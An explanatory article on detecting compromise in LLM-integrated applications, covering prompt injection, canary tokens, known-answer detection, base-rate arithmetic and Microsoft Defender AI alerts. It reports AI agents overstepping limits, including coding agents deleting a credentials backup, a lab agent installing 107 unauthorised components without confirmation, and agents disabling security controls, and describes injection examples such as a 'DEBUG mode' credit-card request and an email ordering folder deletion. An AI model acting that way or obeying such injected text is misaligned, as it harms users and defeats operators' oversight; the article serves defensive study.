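# Treating unexpected LLM output as a security signal in integrated applications

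## What unexpected output can mean, and how to weigh it

An LLM-integrated application is software that passes the output of a large language model (LLM) to users, to other programs or to tools that act on it. Common examples are customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and email assistants. Such an application sometimes does something unexpected, such as linking to an unfamiliar site, revealing part of its confidential instructions or taking an action unrelated to the request. This can be a symptom of compromise, meaning that an outsider has changed what the application does or gained access to information it holds, or it can be an ordinary model error. An operator who notices it can block the output or action, alert a person or log the event for later. The right response depends on how probable compromise is and how much harm would result from missing a compromise or from treating an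 ordinary error as one.

### A request to an email assistant

Suppose the owner of a small building firm uses an assistant that can search, read and send their email. The owner types, "Find the messages about Thursday's site visit and answer anyone who is waiting for me." The application combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and the owner's request into a prompt and sends it to the model.

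The model cannot search the mailbox itself, so it returns a tool call, which is a short, structured text request for the application to run a function. Here the function is an email search for "site visit". Model output has now reached a tool without a person reading it. The search returns four emails, and the application adds this tool output, which the model did not write, to the prompt. The model then returns another tool call, this time to send a message, and fills in the recipient, subject and body. Once the mail server has accepted the message, nobody can reliably recall it. Finally, the model writes a summary for the user. Even this text passes through a program before a person reads it, because the chat window converts it into a formatted page with working links.

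*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request of this kind into eight stages. The model outputs a plan for tool calls at stage four and the final response at stage seven. Stages three to five, in which the application sends the model a prompt, receives its plan and runs the chosen tools, can repeat. An investigator who wants to know why the assistant did something odd will usually start with the session trace, which is the recorded sequence of tool calls, arguments and tool outputs in one run.

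### Prompt injection and the risk that remains

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker is the person typing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a financial agent to discard its safety guidelines, enter a "DEBUG mode" and print the last ten credit card numbers it processed. In the indirect form, the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as an email or web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications built for the paper. The attacker in these cases needs no account on the application and never talks to it, so someone could attack the email assistant knowing only the builder's address.

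An injected email can look mundane. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker claims in the message body that the previous search failed and asks the agent to delete the "Project" folder to clear the cache. The user may not be able to see the instruction. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a survey of risks for industry and public authorities, describes Unicode characters that a model processes but a screen does not display. It lists, as one possible result, an email sent from the victim's own inbox containing the chat history. Greshake and colleagues also noted that an assistant that reads and sends mail could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, like a computer worm.

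In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never treats data as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token, whether the earlier ones came from the operator or from a stranger. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark untrusted passages, or search the input for injection attempts, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable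 deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an unprivileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf.

The argument is based on how the models work, and David C hedges it by calling it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. It leaves open how rare successful attacks might become, but it is a reason not to rely on any filter to stop them all, and he warns readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" the problem. He prefers to use ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model writes. He endorses a simple rule for this, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the email assistant from sending mail as soon as it opened a stranger's message, which would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.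 An operator who still lets it send mail in that situation accepts some of the risk.

Detection is still useful. David C advises operators to record enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. He singles out failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to perfect an attack, and the early ones may fail visibly. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position from the software engineering premise that no system of any size is free of defects. They argue that operators should therefore treat security failures in these applications as expected operating conditions and prepare to respond. But the NCSC said in August 2026, after AI models under evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be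 enough".

### Seven explanations of one stray email

Suppose the assistant has forwarded the site-visit correspondence to an address that does not appear in the builder's request. At least seven explanations fit:

- Someone manipulated the model. One of the four emails contained an injected instruction, and the model followed it.
- An outsider has breached another part of the application. Zhang and colleagues describe an intruder on the server who alters the system prompt in memory, so that the agent keeps choosing a tool that leaks data. The inbox may then contain nothing suspicious.
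- The model invented the address, as models invent citations and prices.
- Chance produced it. Applications commonly let a model pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a stray copy once and not again.
- The vendor updated the model, or a developer edited the system prompt, and the assistant's habits changed.
- The request was unusual but honest. Perhaps the builder said an hour earlier that his architect should see everything about the site.
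- The agent exceeded its task unprompted. It inferred that the recipient would find the correspondence useful and sent it.

Of the seven cases, only manipulation and the breach are compromises. The forwarded message looks the same in all of them, so telling them apart takes other evidence. An injected instruction leaves its text in the tool output, which can be checked in the session trace. If a thief is using the assistant's credentials from outside, the mail server may hold sent messages that match no tool call. An update tends to change behavior for many users starting on the same date. Rerunning the same prompt can reveal random variation, but a normal second result does not rule out an injection, because injections may also succeed only some of the time.

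Official guidance recognises both attacks and ordinary faults as causes of unexpected output. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that "degraded or unusual performance could indicate compromise". It also describes agents that go wrong without an attacker, such as one assigned to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks organisations to consider an agent that "misunderstood its task, exceeded its intended scope or was manipulated". Greshake and colleagues recall that the behaviour of Bing's assistant unsettled the public soon after its launch, without any adversarial prompting.

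Of the innocent causes, overreach by the agent deserves the most attention because it produces actions, whereas invention mostly produces wrong text. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study in which people supervised an inbox and calendar agent, distinguishes action overreach, such as calling an airport when the task did not require it, from data overreach, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. Either could look like the work of an intruder. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of failures that users reported, classed 7.5% of the reports as actions outside the intended scope of the task and another 1.3% as cases where the agent bypassed or disabled a security control to proceed. These percentages are shares of reported failures, so they do not measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

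*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents take actions the user has not authorised. The researchers gave harmless requests to four coding products in 500 test scenarios, about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asks for a tidy-up of a folder containing some rubbish and the only backup of the firm's production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the backup. In the three products that let the agent proceed on its own, between 5.4% and 27.7% of runs included an unauthorised action, depending on the product and the model inside it. In the fourth, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. When the researchers removed a passage that spelled out what the user consented to, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios. The scenarios contain deliberate temptations,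 so everyday rates may well be lower.

A real incident shows how closely overreach can resemble an attack. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory that ran six AI agents. The lead researcher forwarded a social media thread about a developer tool to the main agent for discussion. Six hours earlier, an oversight agent had passed on his decision not to install that tool. When he asked the main agent for its insights from the day, it recommended the tool. He wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent replied that with his approval it would install the tool, then began without waiting for him to confirm. Within twelve minutes it had added 107 unauthorised components, overwritten the registry of its 17 existing skills, and attempted a command that needs administrator rights.

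That session trace fits the pattern of indirect prompt injection, in which outside text goes in and privileged, unrequested actions come out. Yet the thread was written for human programmers, and nobody had planted an instruction in it. The logs of the previous two weeks showed nothing comparable, but rarity would not have settled whether this was an attack. Cuadros and Maiga are careful about the cause, because the agent already favoured the tool, its instructions conflicted, and a single case cannot show that the thread triggered the behaviour. Stopping the agent was still right. An operator who has to decide in the moment may be right to intervene even if it would be wrong to call the event an attack.

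### From a signal to a probability

An operator choosing a response needs an estimate of how probable compromise is, given the odd output. Four quantities go into it. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes them as conditional probabilities, with *A* for an alarm and *I* for an intrusion:

- The false-positive rate is Pr(A | not I), the share of harmless items that a detector flags.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is Pr(A | I), the share of real attacks that it flags.
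- Precision is Pr(I | A), the share of flagged items that are real attacks.
- The base rate is Pr(I), the share of all items that are attacks before any detector has looked.

The term "false alarm rate" can be confusing in the older literature. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, points out that Stefan Axelsson, whose 2000 paper introduced the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection, used the term to mean the false-positive rate. It sounds like the share of alarms that are false, which is a different and often far larger number. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats Axelsson's illustration of the difference. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if the test misses nobody, about 101 people in every 10,000 will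 test positive, and only one of them will be ill. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result.

Bayes' rule gives the correct calculation, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not. The rule then reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

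The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the reply is manipulated, divided by its probability if the reply is normal. For a detector, that is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Posterior odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*). When the signal is a detector's flag, this probability is the detector's precision.

In an example with invented numbers, one reply in 10,000 is manipulated, so a million replies contain 100 manipulated ones. A signal that appears in 50% of manipulated replies and 0.0001% of normal ones flags 50 manipulated replies and about one normal reply, so a flagged reply has about a 98% chance of being manipulated. A second signal appears in 80% of manipulated replies and 5% of normal ones. It has better recall, but it flags 49,995 normal replies along with 80 manipulated ones, so the chance is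 only about 0.16%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by each signal's likelihood ratio, which is 500,000 for the first and 16 for the second, gives the same results.

So when attacks are rare, a low false-positive rate matters much more than high recall. Raising the weaker signal's recall from 80% to 100% would raise the probability from 0.16% to 0.2%, while cutting its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.05% would raise it to about 14%. High traffic volume adds a practical burden. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that in network monitoring, a false-positive rate of 1% already means thousands of false alarms a day.

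The same arithmetic applies to out-of-scope actions. Suppose again that one session in 10,000 is manipulated and, generously, that every manipulated session contains an out-of-scope action. If 5.4% of unmanipulated sessions also contain one, the lowest rate that Qu and colleagues found among the permissive products, then a session with such an action has about a 0.2% chance of having been manipulated. If the rate in unmanipulated sessions is 0.2%, the lowest for the product that asks first, that chance rises to nearly 5%. Keeping an agent within scope therefore also makes any remaining out-of-scope action stronger evidence of manipulation.

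Operators seldom know the base rate of attacks on their own application, and the estimated probability of manipulation depends on it. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulated, the weaker signal would imply a 1.6% probability instead of 0.16%. Operators can multiply the ratios of several signals, but the product is correct only when the signals are independent both among manipulated replies and among normal ones. A strange recipient and a strange attachment often share a cause, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

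### The cost of each response

*A Survey on Security Metrics* describes the cost of intrusion detection as the expense of operating it plus the damage from the attacks it misses. Blocking adds a further cost, that of stopping honest work. Let *p* be the probability of compromise once the signal has appeared, *L* the loss from a compromise that runs its course, *C* the cost of a wrongful block, *A* the cost of a review, and *d* the share of the loss suffered before a reviewer acts. The expected cost of each response is then:

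- log: $pL$
- alert: $A + pdL$
- block: $(1-p)C$

Logging alone lets any attack proceed. Alerting requires a review every time and, if the attack is real, allows the loss that occurs before the reviewer steps in. Blocking causes a loss of *C* only when there is no attack.

Setting the expressions equal in pairs gives the points at which the cheapest response changes. Alerting becomes cheaper than logging when *p* exceeds $A/((1-d)L)$, and blocking becomes cheaper than alerting when *p* exceeds $(C-A)/(C+dL)$. If *L* is 10,000, *C* is 2,000 and *A* is 20, all in the same currency, and *d* is 0.3, logging is cheapest when *p* is below about 0.3%, alerting from there to about 40%, and blocking above that.

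| Probability of compromise | Log | Alert | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (the signal with 80% recall) | 16 | 25 | 1,997 |
| 5% (roughly, an overstep by an agent that asks first) | 500 | 170 | 1,900 |
| 98% (the signal with 50% recall) | 9,800 | 2,960 | 40 |

These numbers are also invented, but researchers have measured precision at low base rates in hijacked agent sessions. They have also measured the downsides of blocking, using fifteen detectors inside an agent.

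*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection*, which concerns attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate programs, recommends tolerating more false positives and having human analysts review them, to avoid missing real attacks. For the signal in the first row of the table, the formulas give a cost of about 1,000,000 to review every flag in a million replies, and about 560,000 of prevented loss. Review would be worth its cost if it were cheaper, if attacks were more common or if the possible loss were greater.

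The thresholds depend heavily on what the assistant is about to do. A reviewer who arrives after an email has gone out can prevent little, so *d* is close to 1 for sending. At *d* = 0.9, alerting is worthwhile only between 2% and 18%, and blocking is better above that. In the laboratory incident, a person stopped the agent after twelve minutes, but the 107 components were already in place. The oversight agent's routine review came about eighteen hours after the episode began. The loss from a wrongful block varies as much. If the block only withholds a draft that the user can request again, *C* might be 50, and blocking is then the best response from about 1%. Consistent with this, the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before those with high impact. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents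 for cyber defense* reports a related framework for automated defences, in which the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person without changing the system.

The formulas simplify a good deal. They assume that a block always works, but an injected email stays in the inbox after the application stops one message, and the next request may bring it back into the prompt. They assume that reviewers always judge correctly and are as careful on the thousandth review of the week as on the first. They give a log no value, although it may help an investigator find other victims and is often the only way to estimate the base rate. They also assume that the output goes through when the application raises an alert. An application that instead holds an email until someone approves it brings *d* close to zero but makes honest users wait. *L* counts only losses from compromise. The agent in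 the laboratory overwrote its registry with no attacker present, and an operator who fears such damage has reason to intervene at a lower *p* than the thresholds suggest.

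## A secret string appears in a reply: canary tokens

A canary token is a unique string that an operator plants where nothing should repeat it, so its appearance elsewhere shows a leak. *Canary Tokens for LLMs* traces the idea to honeytokens, such as fake cloud credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. In an LLM-integrated application, operators usually put the string in the system prompt, which the model reads with every request and users never see. No legitimate reply needs to include it.

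### How the check works

The check has four steps:

1. The application generates a random string, either once per deployment or anew for each session.
2. It inserts the string into the system prompt.
3. It searches every reply and every outgoing tool call for the string, including arguments such as the body of an email.
4. If it finds the string, it stops the output and notifies someone.

Using a single string per deployment is simpler because all sessions can share one system prompt, but a different string for each session also identifies which conversation leaked it.

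The third step needs care when the application displays a reply while the model is still writing it. The string usually spans several tokens, so a program that inspects each token separately would miss it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a system, *CanaryRAG*, that collects the output in buffers that can hold at least the longest canary. It searches each buffer together with the previous one, so it can find a string split between them. An operator who wants to block the leak must also hold back the newest text until the search is done. Otherwise the user may already have received half the string and all the text before it.

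A chance match is negligible if the string is long enough. A 128-bit string, which takes 32 hexadecimal characters, has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Suppose an application produces a billion replies of 4,000 characters each. The string could begin at no more than 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> positions, so the probability of even one chance match is at most

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-26}$$

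This holds however the model writes, provided that the string is random and did not influence the text. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) reports shorter default strings in two open-source detectors, with 16 hexadecimal characters in Vigil and 8 in Rebuff. Eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion values. If a coding assistant printed ten eight-character identifiers in each of a million replies, the probability of a chance match would be about 0.2%. A longer string removes this problem and adds almost no overhead.

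### What a match shows

A match shows that the output reproduced at least the planted part of the hidden instructions, or a copy of it, but not that anyone stole data. The system prompt may contain nothing valuable, and the application may have stopped the reply in time. However, Gakh and Bahsi point out that an attacker can use a leaked prompt to copy the application or plan further attacks. *PromptKeeper* (2024), which proposes a defence against such leaks, argues that the system prompt is often a greater competitive advantage than the model, since many companies can use the same model.

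A match also doesn't show that the requester was hostile. *PromptKeeper* cites research in which ordinary, seemingly benign queries caused leaks. The requester may be an employee, with no outsider involved. If the builder's stray email had contained the canary, the agent could not have invented the string by chance. An injected instruction could have caused the leak, but the agent could also have copied its whole prompt into the message without being told to.

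Three kinds of false alarm remain, and all of them involve a real copy of the string:

- A developer who is debugging the application asks it to print its full prompt. If test systems have their own strings, the match itself shows where it came from.
- A user finds a leaked prompt on a forum, pastes it into the chat and asks whether it is genuine. The model quotes it back. Searching the user's message as well as the reply exposes the echo, although the message is still evidence of an earlier leak.
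- A coding assistant opens a log or a test file that contains the string and repeats what it finds. The session trace will show the string in the tool output before it appears in the reply.

The monitoring system can also cause false alarms. If it searches logs that store complete prompts, every record will match, so it should search only the text the model wrote. These everyday events determine the signal's likelihood ratio, because a chance match is so improbable.

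### Leaks without a match

The absence of a match is much weaker evidence. Gakh and Bahsi built an application that answers questions about documents, using the now dated GPT-3.5-Turbo, and collected 11,000 prompts that made it leak its instructions, 1,000 for each of eleven combinations of techniques. With the canary at the start of the system prompt, the default position, Vigil caught none of the leaks and Rebuff caught at most 1% in any group. The model had revealed its instructions but left out the string. Placing the string between two sentences of the instructions did not help Vigil. The researchers suspect that the model treated the string as separate from its instructions and read the punctuation Vigil puts around it as marking a comment.

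They then added a line to the system prompt in Rebuff's version, telling the model that the string was a secret to include only if someone asked for the instructions or similar text. Recall rose to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the group. The added line also makes a match weaker evidence that the instructions leaked, because the model may now respond to a request for them by revealing only the string.

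The canary check may also have caused some false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi do not give a false-positive rate for it alone, but Rebuff as a whole flagged 3.4% of 1,000 benign prompts. Its other detectors, measured separately, flagged 2.1%, 0.7% and none. Even if they never flagged the same prompt, about 0.6%, or six prompts, remain unexplained and may have come from the canary check. If one reply in 10,000 were a leak, a check with 72% recall and a 0.6% false-positive rate would be right in only about 1% of its alerts. Six prompts are too few for a firm estimate, but they are a good reason to test the added line on harmless traffic before relying on it.

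Even a well-placed canary can miss a leak if the model paraphrases the instructions, translates them, or quotes only a part that does not contain the string. Gakh and Bahsi describe an attack that makes the model reverse the word order or add a prefix to each sentence, after which the attacker restores the original. Comparing replies with the full system prompt would catch a verbatim leak that omitted the canary, but it takes more computation and would also miss these transformations. *PromptKeeper* treats leakage as a matter of degree and compares outputs generated with and without the system prompt, looking for differences that suggest a leak.

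Many attacks can succeed without repeating any of the system prompt, such as an injected email that makes the builder's assistant forward the site-visit correspondence. The canary check will find nothing in these cases, so a clean result is not evidence against such an attack. An operator can also plant another string in a decoy document that no legitimate request should retrieve, but this detects only attacks that reach the decoy.

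### Block, alert, then replace the string

Blocking is the right first response to a match, because no user needs to see the string and a wrongful block usually loses one reply. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half of all matches are harmful leaks and the rest come from developers and pasted text. Suppose also that a leak causes a loss of 1,000, a wrongful block 50 and a review 20, and that 30% of the loss from a leak occurs before a reviewer acts. The expected loss per match is then 500 for logging, 170 for alerting and 25 for blocking. Blocking has the lowest expected loss until the probability of a harmful leak falls below about 9%.

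A precision of 1% would be too low to justify blocking, but the application can reduce the harm of a wrongful block. When *PromptKeeper* detects a leak, it generates a new reply from a dummy prompt, which has the same structure as the original but contains only general instructions. An honest user still gets an answer, and an attacker cannot easily tell that the attempt triggered a check. If this reduced the harm of a wrongful block to 5, blocking would be the less harmful choice at any probability above about 0.5%. If the output is a tool call, the application can refuse to run it.

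The block should also trigger an alert, because it stops only one output. The same person may try again by asking for a translation, which the check would miss. The reviewer should look in the session trace for what prompted the leak, which could be a user's message, a tool output or a developer's test. If the canary is well tested, these reviews should be rare enough to be manageable.

The operator should then replace the string. Someone who has seen it can tell the model to leave it out of the next reply, or can paste it into other conversations to set off false alarms. The operator should replace it even after a successful block, because part of the string may have escaped and changing it takes little effort. The operator should also keep the old string on a separate list. If it turns up again, it points to a copy of the earlier leak rather than a new leak of the current prompt.

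OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security standards, included canary tokens in version 0.0.1 of its Large Language Model Security Verification Standard (OWASP, 2024), a draft described in its *Preface* as a "first alpha release". In the chapter *V5. Secure LLM Integration*, item 5.7 advised developers to consider placing canary tokens in prompts and checking replies for them. Item 5.8 added an entropy check, which measures how unpredictable the characters in a reply are, to find encoded data that the canary check would miss. This may expose some encodings, but text with its words in reverse order could still pass because its character frequencies barely change. Item 8.2, in *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, called for logging and alerting when events such as the appearance of a canary suggested a prompt leak. These items did not mention blocking the reply or replacing the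 string.

OWASP describes its current standard for AI systems, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0, as a catalogue of 191 testable requirements. It has chapters on output control and on monitoring, but its overview doesn't mention canary tokens or present the standard as a replacement for the 2024 draft. The guidance in an earlier edition's chapter, available in Japanese translation as *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, was to record details such as the system prompt version without storing prompts or replies by default. An application that doesn't store replies has to search each one for the canary as it is produced, because it will have no text to search later.

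### The reverse test: known-answer detection

Known-answer detection also uses a secret string, but the warning sign is that the string is missing from the reply. Before the application passes an email or web page to its main model, it sends the text to a detection model with an instruction to repeat a random key once and ignore the text that follows. If the text is harmless, the model should return the key. If the text contains an injected instruction, the model may follow that instead and omit the key. This can reveal an injection before the main model acts on it, even if the attacker isn't trying to extract the system prompt. The method requires an extra model call for each piece of untrusted text.

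Liu, Jia and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 and a seven-character key in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023). They used seven text-processing tasks, including summarisation and spam detection, with 100 clean samples for each. The detector raised no false alarms on six tasks but flagged 7% of the clean samples in hate-speech detection, possibly because the model refused to process some hateful posts and so didn't return the key. With only 100 samples per task, the true false-alarm rate on the other six could still be about 3%.

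The strongest attack in the study combined a fake answer to the application's task with an order to ignore earlier instructions. The detector missed between 0% and 12% of these injections, depending on the task. It did far worse against some simpler attacks. When the application's task was correcting grammar and the attacker wanted a sentiment label instead, the detector missed 53% of plain injected instructions, 76% of those preceded by an order to ignore previous instructions, and 86% of those preceded by a fake answer. Most of the missed injections also succeeded against the application. They overrode the application's instruction to correct the grammar but not the detector's instruction to repeat the key, so a returned key does not prove that a text is safe.

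Two years later, much of the same team tried to fix this by making the detection model easier to manipulate. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) alternated between two steps. They optimised injected prompts to escape detection while still misleading the main model, then trained the detection model to leave out the key when it read those prompts and return it when it read clean text. They assumed that the attacker knew both models and the wording of the detection instruction, but not the key. The false-positive rate was close to zero in every experiment, and the detector missed at most 7% of injections in nine existing attacks. Ordinary known-answer detection had a false-positive rate of up to 10% on some tasks and missed up to 21% of injections optimised by computer.

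DataSentinel is less effective when the attacker wants the application to do its normal task but get the wrong answer, such as a spammer who wants a spam filter to label a message "non-spam". Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) reviewed a wider set of defences in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* and found them less successful than previously reported when the tests included attackers who adapt to them.

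A missing key is weaker evidence than a matching canary because harmless text may have distracted the detection model. The application can leave the suspect text out of the prompt, log the event and tell the user what it skipped. The builder's assistant might then leave one of the four emails unread. This does little harm if the assistant names the email so that the builder can open it himself, but more if it doesn't mention the email and a client is left waiting for an answer.

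## A malicious link appears in a reply: Microsoft's alert and EchoLeak

An operator can also check the web addresses in a model's replies against a list of known phishing sites, which imitate trustworthy ones to collect passwords or payment details. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security monitoring service, does this for applications that use models hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a reply contains a phishing address, Microsoft concludes that the application, its model or its data is corrupt. That is a much broader conclusion than a canary token supports, since a token shows only that a particular string leaked.

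### What the alert claims

The alert is titled "Corrupted AI application\model\data directed a phishing attempt at a user" and has High severity. According to Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, it is triggered when the application "has actively shared a known malicious URL used for phishing" with a user. The description says the URL originated in the application, the model or the data the application can access, but does not explain how Defender determines this. Two related alerts, also High severity, cover a phishing URL that a user sent to the application and one whose origin is unclear. The first alert has the same title, description and severity in Microsoft's *Alerts for AI workloads (Preview)*, an earlier version of the list.

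In Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, a High rating means "a high probability that your resource is compromised", with high confidence in both the finding and the malicious intent. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, lists four possible causes, all involving an attacker: poisoned training data, an earlier attack that changed the application's knowledge sources, tampered system instructions, and unauthorised access to the system.

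In February 2026, Microsoft extended its AI alerts to agents built with its Foundry service (danielavillarreal, 2026, *Extending Defender's AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents*). The agent version of the phishing alert adds the agent's tools to the possible origins. Another High alert covers a malicious address in a tool output. According to its description, the agent has also shared the address with a user, which Microsoft again treats as a sign of corruption. The alert's title leaves out this second condition, and on its own suggests that an agent could trigger the alert by opening one phishing email, before writing anything.

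### Does a phishing address show compromise?

Suppose a stranger emails the builder a fake invoice with a link to a phishing site. The builder asks the assistant to summarise his unread mail, and the summary includes the link. The case fits Microsoft's description because the address is malicious and came from data the application can access. But nobody has changed what the assistant does or gained access to the mailbox. Microsoft asks analysts using another product, Defender for Identity, to sort alerts into true positives, benign true positives and false positives. A category like "benign true positive" would suit the builder's case, since the alert correctly flags the address but wrongly implies that the application was compromised.

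How strongly a match suggests manipulation depends on what the application normally reads. Suppose attackers manipulate one reply in 10,000, and a fifth of the manipulated replies contain a listed address. That makes 20 matches in a million replies. If an email assistant also repeats a phishing link from the inbox in one normal reply in 5,000, about 200 normal replies match too, and only about 9% of all matches come from manipulation. A chatbot that reads only the operator's own manuals might produce one normal match in a million replies, which would raise the share to about 95%. But such a chatbot also gives attackers fewer openings. If they manipulated only one reply in 100,000, the share would be about 67%. These numbers are invented, and Microsoft's list of alerts gives no false-positive rate to use instead.

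At least four explanations do not involve a compromise, and different records can confirm or exclude them:

- The user supplied the address, perhaps by asking whether a link was safe. The user's messages will show this, including those from earlier in the conversation. Microsoft has a separate alert for addresses that users send, but anas_hadidi explains it only in terms of users trying to corrupt or manipulate the system.
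- A retrieved page or email contained the address, and the model quoted it. The tool outputs in the session trace will show the address and the text around it. If that text tells the model to give users the link, the likelier explanation is prompt injection. If the page belongs to the operator, its edit history will show who added the link, and an outsider's edit would mean that the data really is corrupt.
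- The model invented a plausible domain that a criminal happens to own. The full prompt, including the system prompt and every tool output, will then contain no trace of the address. Poisoned training data could produce the same result, so the operator should also search any data used to fine-tune the model. Rerunning the prompt may help, because an invented address is more likely to vary, but models can also repeat their inventions.
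- The threat list is wrong or out of date. The history of the entry will show when the provider added it, why, and whether the provider has since removed it. A scan of the page from the day of the reply is better evidence than a visit a week later, since the owner of a hacked site may have cleaned it in the meantime.

Listed addresses can also be ambiguous because criminals abuse legitimate websites. In a ChatGPT-themed phishing campaign that Microsoft analysed, the button in the email sent people through a series of such sites before they reached the attacker's page. A list that includes a whole domain because of one abused page will also flag the domain's harmless pages.

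The operator can remove the link before determining the cause. A phishing site can harm the user whether a hijacked model or an accurate email summary led them there, and if the list is wrong, the user loses only a link. Taking the application offline or rebuilding its document index is far more disruptive and needs evidence of compromise. Microsoft's alert may come too late to protect the first user, because it describes an address that the application has already shared. For phishing addresses of unclear origin, anas_hadidi recommends scanning every address before returning it to the user, which would also let the application remove the link in time.

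### Prompt evidence

Several of these explanations depend on what the user typed and what the model read, which security analysts often can't see. Microsoft's optional "user prompt evidence" setting adds suspicious segments of prompts or replies to an alert. According to Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*, an operator turns it on for an Azure subscription, and the excerpts appear in the Azure and Defender portals and in any connected partner products.

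*New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud* (Shiran_H, 2025) gives an example in which a user gets the chatbot of a fictional company, Contoso Outdoors, to reveal secrets from internal data. The alert shows the prompt, the reply with the secrets redacted, and the type of secret. It also names the application, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong, because this chatbot is not supposed to access the organisation's secrets. The user's identity and IP address show who saw the data. The alert also identifies the data store behind the answer, so the analyst can confirm that the leak is genuine and remove the secret.

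The same kinds of evidence would help an operator investigate a phishing link. The investigation can be short if the excerpt shows the user pasting the link. A link missing from the excerpt may still be in an earlier message or far down a web page that the model read, so the operator also needs the full session trace. Microsoft recommends connecting Foundry to Application Insights, its monitoring tool, and warns that incident response may otherwise be ineffective.

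Prompt evidence creates a privacy risk, since an excerpt from the builder's assistant could show a client's email to whoever reviews the alerts. Microsoft says Defender scans only text, so it would not find a phishing address inside an image.

### Attempts, leaked data and phishing links compared

Other Defender alerts concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. According to Microsoft, its Prompt Shields classifier filters or annotates the jailbreaks it detects, and Defender passes the result to the security team. Defender has separate alerts for jailbreaks that Prompt Shields blocked and for those it detected but let through. Another alert covers passwords or keys in a reply.

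| Alert | Severity | What has happened | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak blocked | Medium | A classifier stopped a suspicious prompt | Log it, and alert someone if the attempts continue |
| Jailbreak detected but not blocked | Medium | A suspicious prompt got past the filter | Alert someone to read the reply and any tool calls |
| Credentials in a reply | Medium | A reply contained an apparent password or key | Block the reply if there is time, alert someone and replace the credential |
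| Phishing address in a reply | High | A user received a listed address | Remove the link and alert someone to find its source |

The severity ratings make more sense as measures of confidence than of harm. Microsoft bases them on the level of confidence in Defender's finding and in malicious intent. A match with a known phishing address is strong evidence that someone intended harm, even if it is unclear who put the address in the reply. A classifier's flag on a prompt is less certain evidence. A leaked password may be easy to recognise, but it does not show intent, because the model may have learned it from training data or retrieved it in response to an innocent question. Microsoft does not explain the individual ratings, so this is an inference from its general definitions.

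The Medium rating for a blocked jailbreak fits those definitions poorly. Microsoft's general guide mentions blocked attacks under Low and says that Defender for Cloud does not usually report them. In Defender for Endpoint, which protects computers and phones, Microsoft rates malware that antivirus software stopped before it infected the device as "Informational". Giving blocked and unblocked jailbreaks the same severity also hides whether the model had a chance to follow the prompt, which is what matters most to an operator.

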